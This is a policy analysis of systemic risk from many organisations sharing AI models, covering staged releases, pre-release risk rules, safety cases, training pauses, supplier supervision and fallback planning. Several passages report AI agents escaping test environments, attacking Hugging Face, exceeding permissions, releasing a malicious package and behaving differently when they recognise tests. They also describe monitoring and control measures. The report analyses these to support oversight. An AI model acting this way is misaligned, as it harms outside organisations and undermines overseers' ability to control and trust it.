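Suppose that a provider has 10,000 customer organisations and an update is faulty. If all of them receive it at once, all 10,000 are exposed. If the provider starts with 100, and this first stage reveals the fault nine times in ten, the expected number exposed is

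0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090

The harm to the first 100 organisations may be impossible to undo, but discovering the fault there can protect the other 9,900. The paper's assumption that detection never helps leaves out this possibility, because in its model the fault strikes all exposed agents at once.

The staged release also reduces losses in the worst cases, with ES falling from 21 to about 3.2. In the original example, a faulty update added a loss of 100 at every organisation. With the staged release, nine out of ten faulty updates hit only 1% of organisations, so each adds an average loss of 1. Most of the remaining ES comes from the tenth faulty update, which still reaches everyone.

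Nagaraj and Lee reasonably count staged release as a way of reducing g, the exposed share, but the reduction lasts only if the first stage reveals the fault. If nobody monitors the first 100 organisations, the provider widens access on schedule and all 10,000 receive the faulty update. Monitoring can't limit exposure if the provider releases the update to all of them at once, because the warning comes too late.

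A first stage is more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. If each of the 100 organisations processes 50 documents a day, they process 5,000 in total. An error that affects 1 document in 1,000 is then almost certain to occur on the first day, though somebody still has to recognise it. An error that affects 1 in 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of occurring that day, but after full release it would occur about five times a day across all customers. Rare errors also do less damage per day than common ones, which gives the provider some time to find those that the first stage misses.

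The first 100 customers must also resemble the rest. Anthropic's checks on small groups missed the Claude faults of 2025, which affected some hosting platforms much more than others. A first stage limited to an unaffected platform would not reveal the fault.

A second stage can reduce exposure further. If the provider expands the release from 100 customers to 1,000 before updating everyone, and each stage independently catches nine faults in ten, expected exposure falls to 280 customers. Real stages are unlikely to be independent, because a fault that the first stage misses is probably hard to detect.

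The extreme case is a dormant fault, such as a backdoor set to act on a certain date. It doesn't show at any stage, so starting with 100 customers or adding more stages doesn't help. All 10,000 organisations receive the fault, and it can affect them all on the trigger date.

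## What can be prevented before a model is released?

Before a staged release reaches its first 100 customers, the provider has usually decided which harms to look for, tested the model and added safeguards. It can hold the model back at any of these steps, as OpenAI did in 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The steps before release

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes how safety engineers approach a release. They list what could cause harm, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, add measures that reduce the risk, and estimate again. They repeat this until they find the remaining risk acceptable or decide against release. Checklists and experienced specialists help with the first step, but nobody can be certain the list is complete.

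The EU has turned much of this into law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce the risks, to protect the models against theft and tampering, and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means. The Code's chapter on safety and security takes a provider through roughly these steps:

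1. The provider names the risks. It must consider four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others that its own model might pose.
2. It sets thresholds in advance, usually by describing what a model would have to be able to do to reach each level of risk, and states which levels it would not accept.
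3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Outside evaluators must normally run tests too, with exceptions, for instance if the provider has searched for a qualified one without success.
4. It compares the results with its thresholds, leaving a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. It applies safeguards, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it, and protects the weights from theft.
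6. It goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise it restricts the model, holds it back or adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. When it does release the model, it gives the EU's AI Office a report on what it found.

Gipiškis and colleagues consider deciding how much risk is acceptable the hardest step, because it combines technical and moral judgement. Even if tests showed that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stopping work at every hospital in a region for a day, someone would still have to judge whether faster paperwork justified that risk. In older industries, engineers can often look up a limit in a technical standard that legislators have approved, but general-purpose AI has no such standard. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that under the AI Act, a provider's engineers or managers should not make the moral judgement alone and should find out what society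 accepts. The Code nevertheless leaves each provider to propose its own thresholds.

OpenAI had a similar procedure before the Code existed. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people could already do with existing tools), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three areas met these criteria in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's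 leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

This procedure would not cover the faulty update in the invented example. A model can drop the word "not" without having any dangerous ability, and a doctor who notices the error in time can correct it. Providers have to catch such faults with ordinary quality checks, like the benchmarks and small test groups that missed the Claude faults in 2025. The most elaborate preventive controls therefore deal with what a highly capable model could do, and only indirectly with what happens when thousands of organisations depend on a mediocre one.

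The EU's threshold has a similar bias. Hacker and colleagues object that counting computation may miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure, while including large models that few people rely on. A small model that reads referral letters for most hospitals in a region could fall outside Article 55. The Commission can designate models on other grounds, but Hacker and colleagues think these grounds remain tied to the most advanced models.

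### Safety cases

A test result shows how a model behaved in the test, but someone still has to explain why that makes the model safe enough to use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

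A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company". Its writers break the claim into parts and give evidence for each. For this claim, they might argue that the model will rarely try to leave its test environment, that the environment will usually hold, and that the monitoring system will usually catch an escape. If each of these protections fails independently in 1 run in 100, all three fail in 1 run in a million.

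A critical reader would question the word "independently". Suppose that in 1 run out of 1,000, a single software flaw disables both the test environment and the monitoring system. All three protections then fail in about 1 run out of 91,000, eleven times as often as if their failures were independent. The written argument shows the reader which assumption to check, but it doesn't remove the flaw.

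OpenAI began to require something similar after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents for any frontier run of reinforcement learning to continue. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

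The guidelines cover three kinds of protection. The first is training that discourages unwanted behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to repair flawed training tasks, so that a model does not earn points by cheating, and to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The second is containment, in which developers use partly trained versions of the model to look for ways out of the environment and then close any they find. The third is live monitoring, with records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.

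卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that under the proposal a member of another team also writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, later undermines the case, a prepared plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

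This is stricter than asking whether a model passed its tests, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the case, and people outside the company would give the auditors' findings more weight than an employee's dissent. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. By November the company had gone somewhat further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass separate safety reviews before it moves from research to internal use and from internal use to customers.

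### Two decisions about Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's highest threshold. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Its framework therefore required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that a significant number of research projects related to Astra or cybersecurity stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, before more employees could use it.

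On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Reaching the highest threshold therefore required OpenAI to add safeguards but did not stop the release, and OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. The arrangement has advantages, since defenders can use the strongest functions to find flaws in their own software while most customers get a more limited tool. But it depends on the filters continuing to work, the testers being trustworthy, and nobody stealing the weights.

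OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited the model as one it had held back.

OpenAI had good reason to wait, because customers give agents passwords and access to their systems on the assumption that the agents will respect such limits. The same weakness in agents at thousands of companies would have been a shared fault, like the one in the faulty update, with the added danger that the agents could act on other systems. But nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented. If OpenAI had released the model, its outer safeguards might have caught most of the failures, or customers might have found failures that the tests missed. Successful prevention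 leaves little evidence, which makes it harder to defend to people who see only the delay.

### Pauses in training, and who promises them

In August 2026 OpenAI also paused work on models still in training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of that run to 28 August.

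The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert involves a likely violation of a critical security limit, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted more than four days, but too late to prevent a password theft that takes seconds. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

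These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October. It dates the escape to 2 September, but 20 September fits an 11-day halt that ended on 1 October.

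Both pauses are over. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI has built a central control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings are a reason for outside checks. They also show that a pause alone does not make a system secure, because its value depends on what the company repairs during the pause and whether anybody tests the repairs.

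OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, says the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The company complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants developers to agree on capability thresholds that none of them may pass before demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would test whether people can still monitor what the model does.

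*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. Monitoring could fall behind these advances, and a common limit on capability would give it time to catch up. The proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

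Perplexity has weaknesses for this purpose. According to TechCrunch, Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Such techniques could therefore make a model more dangerous without it crossing the limit. OpenAI has published its own perplexity values, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

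Companies used to make firmer promises about stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early company policies, which all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop in February 2026 with version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for developing more capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

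The case for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead and the public may be no safer. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, and the new condition frees Anthropic from having to pause then. The company has not ruled out delays, and told TechCrunch that it was postponing the first, largest stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons unrelated to any incident. Outsiders could not have predicted this decision from the policy or demanded it.

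### What the law requires before release

Because companies can withdraw their promises, it matters what the law requires of them. CIO Dive describes California's approach as requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk, while the EU Code makes them responsible for reducing it and has officials review their documentation. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September.

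| Rule | Main demands before release or for outside checks | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; under the Code, normally use outside evaluators and report to the AI Office | Article 55 is binding, and the Commission has had powers to fine providers since August 2026; signing the Code is voluntary |
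| California: SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on each new frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | A framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems | Signed in September 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, much as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
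| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary; no court can enforce it |

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI wants a national standard that would incorporate recent and pending state laws, including SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and then replace the states' own rules.

The difference between disclosure and a duty to reduce risk matters in a case like GPT-6.1 Astra. SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. A company can choose a cautious framework or a permissive one, and the law mainly requires the company to publish and follow it. Under Article 55, a regulator can ask whether the provider has reduced the risk, but the regulator must still decide how much reduction is enough.

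The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September to go beyond disclosure and set binding requirements for the most advanced systems, including testing standards and independent assessments. Congress had not passed such a law at that point, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were still publishing proposals at the end of November.

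Specialists have supported independent assessment for some time. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The three that stood out were independent audits before deployment, risk assessments before deployment, and the sharing of incident reports and security information. Over 60% of the experts agreed with each of the three in all four areas of risk surveyed, and over 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

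Incident reporting thus ranked alongside the top pre-release measures, even though it starts only after something has gone wrong. It can still help with prevention, because developers can use each other's reports to decide what to test before release. The survey recorded opinions and did not test how well the measures work. It also predates the 2026 tests in which agents attacked outside organisations, and those attacks might have changed some answers about assessment before deployment.

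### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Testing can only find the kinds of failure that testers think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on open-ended problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

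The standards, like the tests, can become outdated. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates back to 2023. If a model has already reached the highest level, a more dangerous successor would get the same rating on the old scale.

Even up-to-date tests can miss rare failures, and so can the first stage of a release, because customers soon run far more tasks than any laboratory does.

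A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises four tests out of five. The tests will then show misbehaviour in 0.2% of cases, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around 0.2% without bringing the estimate closer to 1%.

In its guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop. It also advises hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it. If the graders penalised what they read there, the model might learn to leave its plans out of the written reasoning while still acting on them, and the people who monitor it would lose a warning sign. Hiding the reasoning from graders addresses only part of the problem, because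 a model can also recognise a test without writing that it has.

A model can also behave worse when it mistakenly believes it is in a test. Claude Mythos 5 released its malicious package after persuading itself that the real internet was a simulation. Because a model that thinks it is in a test may behave either better or much worse than it would for customers, testers need to know what it believed before they can interpret what it did.

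### Harm that begins during testing

The attack on Hugging Face came from a test of how dangerous the models were, and it showed that a model can do significant damage before the public has it. Most release rules are written as if it can do little before then. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares such cases to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

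Removing some of a model's safeguards for a test, as OpenAI and AISI did, makes the test more informative but also makes an escape more dangerous. Testing less would leave a provider knowing less about the model it was about to release. OpenAI's answer is to keep running the test, but with stronger isolation, constant monitoring and no live internet. Those conditions make it hard to study some behaviour, such as how an agent treats real websites, which may appear only when employees begin to use the model.

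Internal use of a model also carries risks. Transformer describes how a malicious employee might use an unrestricted model for a cyberattack or give its weights to a foreign government, and how a model that writes research code might quietly falsify experiments, including those meant to make its successors safe. These scenarios are hypothetical, but a review just before public release would come too late to prevent any of them.

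Formal procedures still concentrate on models that customers can use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it complies with the EU Code and Californian law, applies its systemic-risk process to externally deployed models. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's own reviews now start earlier. Article 55 also applies earlier in principle, since it includes systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

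### Models outside the provider's control

A provider that restricts its own model cannot control what others publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that freely downloadable models match the best ones after about three months on average (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, 2025). The estimate is a year old and concerns general capability, so the delay for a particular skill, such as breaking into computer systems, could be shorter or longer. If the delay is still only months, withholding Astra's strongest cyber functions from the public gives defenders some time to repair their software, but does not keep such functions from attackers permanently.

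Safeguards on a downloaded model are also easier to remove, because its holder can retrain it and run it without the provider's filters. Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act relaxes some duties for open models on the grounds that the original provider no longer controls how people use them. Responsibility then moves towards those who adapt or deploy the model. It remains unclear how much someone must change a model before they count as the provider of a new one and take on a provider's duties.

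The exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk, so their developers must assess them before release, just as developers of closed models must. The decision to release matters more for developers of open models because they cannot recall the copies. A staged release offers little protection if the first 100 users can pass the weights on to anyone.

How much a rival's open model matters depends on what the provider is trying to prevent. Attackers who want a dangerous skill can switch to another model that has it. But if the danger is a fault in the provider's own model, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permissions, withholding that model protects the provider's customers from the fault regardless of what anyone else releases.

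## How could dependence on a few models be limited in advance?

When a provider holds back a faulty model, it protects everyone who would have used it. But testing does not reduce the number of organisations that share a model once it is on sale, and good test results may increase that number. If 20 hospitals in a region compare the available models and each picks the safest, all 20 may choose the same one.

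Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 2008 financial crisis. Until then they had mainly checked whether each bank was sound by itself. In the crisis, a bank could protect itself by selling assets, but when many banks did so together, prices fell and they all became weaker. Regulators responded with macroprudential rules, which aim to keep the whole system stable. They required extra capital at the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and they ran stress tests in which many banks faced the same hypothetical recession.

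A supervisor who took this approach to AI would ask how many organisations would be in trouble if a particular model failed, and what they would do that day. The comparison with banking is imperfect because capital has no close equivalent in AI. Capital can absorb almost any loss a bank makes, but a hospital that loses its software needs something specific, such as staff with time to read referral letters.

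### Mapping dependencies

Suppose five banks buy fraud filters from five software firms, and four of those firms send the payment data to the same AI model. Each bank sees only its own supplier. To discover the shared model, somebody would have to collect all five contracts and find out which model each firm uses.

The EU has begun to build such a map for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial firms keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) explains that the registers show supervisors which suppliers support each firm's critical or important functions.

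In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggests indicators for AI suppliers and groups them mainly under criticality, concentration and substitutability. Roughly, these mean how much damage a failure would do, how many firms rely on the same supplier, and how easily they could move to another. If 90 out of 100 banks use one model to draft advertisements, their use is concentrated, but a failure would do little harm. A supervisor has more reason to worry about three large banks that use a model to approve payments and would need six months to replace it.

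In practice, authorities know much less than this. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses. Most respondents collected data on the use of AI, but only a few asked firms how critical an application was. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Even annual collection is slow for this market. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its removal from the API for December 2026, so an annual survey might record the model once, shortly before it was withdrawn.

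Some firms also call a model that they bought and then modified "third-party", while others call it "internally developed". A supervisor who counted only models labelled third-party would miss the purchased models that firms label as their own. Supervisors would also need to map more than the models. Oezcan's (2025) slides on the FSB's work show a supply chain that also includes specialised hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data and the applications that people use.

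Mapping firms' dependence on AI models takes staff time at both the firms and the authorities, and a complete map would be valuable to an attacker. It is still one of the cheaper tools. It is most useful early, because a bank can change supplier more easily before it has built its payment system around one. In 2025 the FSB found that financial firms appeared to make only limited use of generative AI for critical functions.

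### Supervising critical suppliers

Once supervisors know that many firms depend on one supplier, they can supervise that supplier directly. Under DORA, the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology supplier as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list on 18 November 2025. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that the list named 19 companies, and that the authorities considered systemic relevance, substitutability, concentration and the scope of the services.

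National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of these providers: the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services, the telecoms company Orange, and two suppliers of financial data, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group. PayTechLaw adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. None of these 11 companies mainly develops AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell access to such models through their clouds.

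DORA could in principle apply to a model provider. Its definition of a technology service covers digital and data services that a supplier provides continuously through computer systems, which seems to include a model offered through an API. It probably does not include a model that a bank downloads for free and runs itself, because nobody is providing a continuing service.

In the UK, HM Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if a failure or disruption of its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) lists the designated suppliers as units of Amazon Web Services,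 Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

The British test is not specific to cloud computing, so the Treasury could designate OpenAI or Anthropic if enough financial firms came to depend on them. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. The July list met the cloud part of this demand. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) leaves room for further designations.

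Once a supplier is designated, EU supervisors can examine how it manages risk, reports incidents, uses subcontractors and protects its systems. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* explains that in the UK, a designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules similar to those for financial firms. But British oversight covers only the services that the supplier sells to the financial sector. Hospitals that use the same cloud benefit only to the extent that the supplier makes the same improvements for all its customers.

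Supervision should make a failure less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of firms a failure would affect. It could increase that number if more banks choose a supplier because supervision makes it seem safer. HM Treasury says financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, so a bank still needs a plan in case its supplier fails.

### What a working substitute requires

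A hospital that wants a backup model for its summaries needs more than a contract with a second provider. It has to connect the second model, adapt its instructions, compare the new summaries with the original letters, and repeat the comparison whenever either model changes. The second provider also needs enough computing power to take on the extra work when the first model fails. If a model with 60% of the market fails and all its customers move to one with 20%, the second provider's workload quadruples.

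Somebody has to pay for capacity that is idle most of the time. Suppose a provider charges a hospital a fifth of its normal fee to keep capacity in reserve, and the hospital needs it for one day in 100 months. The hospital will have paid 20 months' normal fees for that day. This may still be worth it if the alternative is turning patients away, but a hospital that considers only its own budget may decide against it.

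The studies of language models' shared errors suggest that the second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. A paper procedure or an older, rule-based program is less likely to share them, but it is slower and works only if staff still know how to use it.

Weaker substitutes make errors too. Suppose the main model normally gets 1% of summaries wrong and its substitute 3%. Switching makes things worse if a fault raises the main model's error rate to 2%, but helps if the fault raises it to 10%. The hospital therefore needs to know roughly how bad the fault is before switching, which is hard to judge when the main model is still running and most of its answers look normal.

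### OpenAI and Cursor

In 2026 users of the coding tool Cursor, which offers models from several developers, had to consider replacing OpenAI's models for a reason that no test of a model would reveal. On 14 August SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to the tool. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day and said that Cursor would get no future models. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken them.

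Under the contract, OpenAI had a limited period to cancel after a change of owner, and it says it gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days. A customer with a shorter contract might have had less notice.

Cursor was well placed to manage without OpenAI. OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its user traffic, according to Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. SpaceX also had its own model, Grok 4.5, which was available on every Cursor plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

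With an average of 5%, dependence on OpenAI's models can still vary widely between users. Everyone might use them for one request in 20, or one user in 20 might use them for every request. A user who relied on them entirely would have much more to replace.

OpenAI described three ways for people to keep using the same models. They could enter their own API key and pay OpenAI directly, install OpenAI's coding agent Codex as an extension, or connect through another supplier such as Amazon Bedrock. But using their own key or another supplier worked only for chat and for agents that ran on the user's computer, not for autocomplete, cloud agents, automations or the command-line tool. Codex worked separately and did not change the models behind those features. A team that had built its work around cloud agents would therefore have had to choose a different model or reorganise its work.

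These workarounds replaced the contract but kept the same model, so a new API key would not have avoided a fault in the model itself.

OpenAI extended the service on 12 November instead of cutting off access, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. It set no new deadline, so users did not know whether to finish moving. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra. The deal included stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but Clubic points out that the companies gave almost no details.

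Because the cutoff never happened, nobody learned how well the substitutes would have worked. Users had 11 weeks to prepare for a change to one product, but after a faulty update they might have minutes, and customers of many other products would be looking for a substitute at the same time.

### Keeping a fixed version

A customer can avoid a bad update by staying on a model version it has already tested. Many providers offer such fixed versions, but only for a limited time. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 11 June that it would shut down these models on 11 December, its usual six months' notice. Versions that customers had fine-tuned would stop working that day too, and any program that still called GPT-5 afterwards would get an error message.

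From 1 December 2026, Google redirects requests for the retired Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash models to newer ones instead of returning an error, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps running, but its answers may change. An error message is more disruptive, but it alerts the customer to the change. A hospital that missed the announcement could use the newer model for weeks without having tested it.

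A new version may also cost more. At the prices TecAdmin lists, a company that processes 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month would pay $65 for GPT-5 mini and $200 for its recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra. The smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost only $20, but the company would first have to check that it was good enough.

These retirements can concentrate customers on one model again. OpenAI recommended GPT-6.2 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, GPT-5 pro, o3 and o3-pro, all with the same deadline, so organisations that had depended on four different models could all be using the same new one within a few months. A provider could reduce this risk by giving groups of customers different deadlines, though it would have to run the old models for longer.

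Fixed versions also keep their old flaws, and they do not protect against faults in the systems that run the model. The Claude faults of 2025 came from servers and supporting software, so a customer could have requested the same version as the day before and still received worse answers.

### Keeping a fault local

Separation works best against faults in a shared model if the separate parts do not receive updates at the same time. For example, a provider could divide a region's hospitals into two groups, put neighbouring hospitals in different groups, and update the groups two weeks apart. If somebody noticed a faulty update within those two weeks, patients could go to a neighbouring hospital that had not yet received it. An ordinary staged release might not allow this, because the first customers to receive the update could all be in the same city.

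The hospitals in the later group would also wait two weeks for useful repairs, including security repairs, unless the provider exempted those repairs from the delay. Each exemption would weaken the separation between the two groups by bringing their updates closer together.

Hosting the same model in separate clouds can also limit how many customers a fault reaches. The Claude faults of 2025 barely affected customers who used the models through Google's cloud. But running a service in two clouds costs more than running it in one, and a hidden flaw in the model itself would be present in both.

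### Rehearsing a model that is wrong but still running

A joint exercise can show whether fallback plans still work when many organisations need them at once. Banks already rehearse some crises together. In the 2013 exercise Waking Shark II, for example, London's financial firms practised responding to a cyberattack. In an exercise about a shared AI model, the hardest case may be a failure in which every system still appears to be running.

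In a hypothetical exercise, five banks use the same fraud filter. Each handles 1 million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The filter normally rejects 2,000 genuine payments a day at each bank, and the bank's staff can review 5,000. Without announcing an emergency, the organisers start sending the banks simulated results in which the filter rejects 40,000 genuine payments a day. All the technical monitors still show that the service is available and fast.

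The organisers would first measure how long each bank takes to notice the problem. Complaints will rise, but a bank might suspect a shop's card reader or a real wave of fraud. The organisers would then check whether the banks share what they are seeing. If five banks have the same pattern of excess rejections, the cause is probably a shared supplier rather than a local problem at each bank, but they can find this out only by talking to each other.

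Each bank then has to decide whether to switch the filter off. If it does, all 1,000 fraudulent payments a day may go through, a daily loss of £100,000 at an average of £100 each. An older rule-based filter that catches half of them would reduce the loss to £50,000, if the bank still has the program and someone who can run it. If the bank leaves the faulty filter on, 40,000 genuine payments fail every day. The exercise would show who has the authority to make this choice and how long it takes to reach them.

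The exercise reveals some problems only because all five banks take part. Each may plan to hire extra reviewers from the same contractor, which cannot serve them all. Customers whose card fails usually try another. If two banks' filters each wrongly reject 4% of payments and their errors are independent, a customer with a card from each bank will have both fail about once in 600 purchases. If the filters reject the same purchases, trying the second card doesn't help, and both fail once in 25 purchases.

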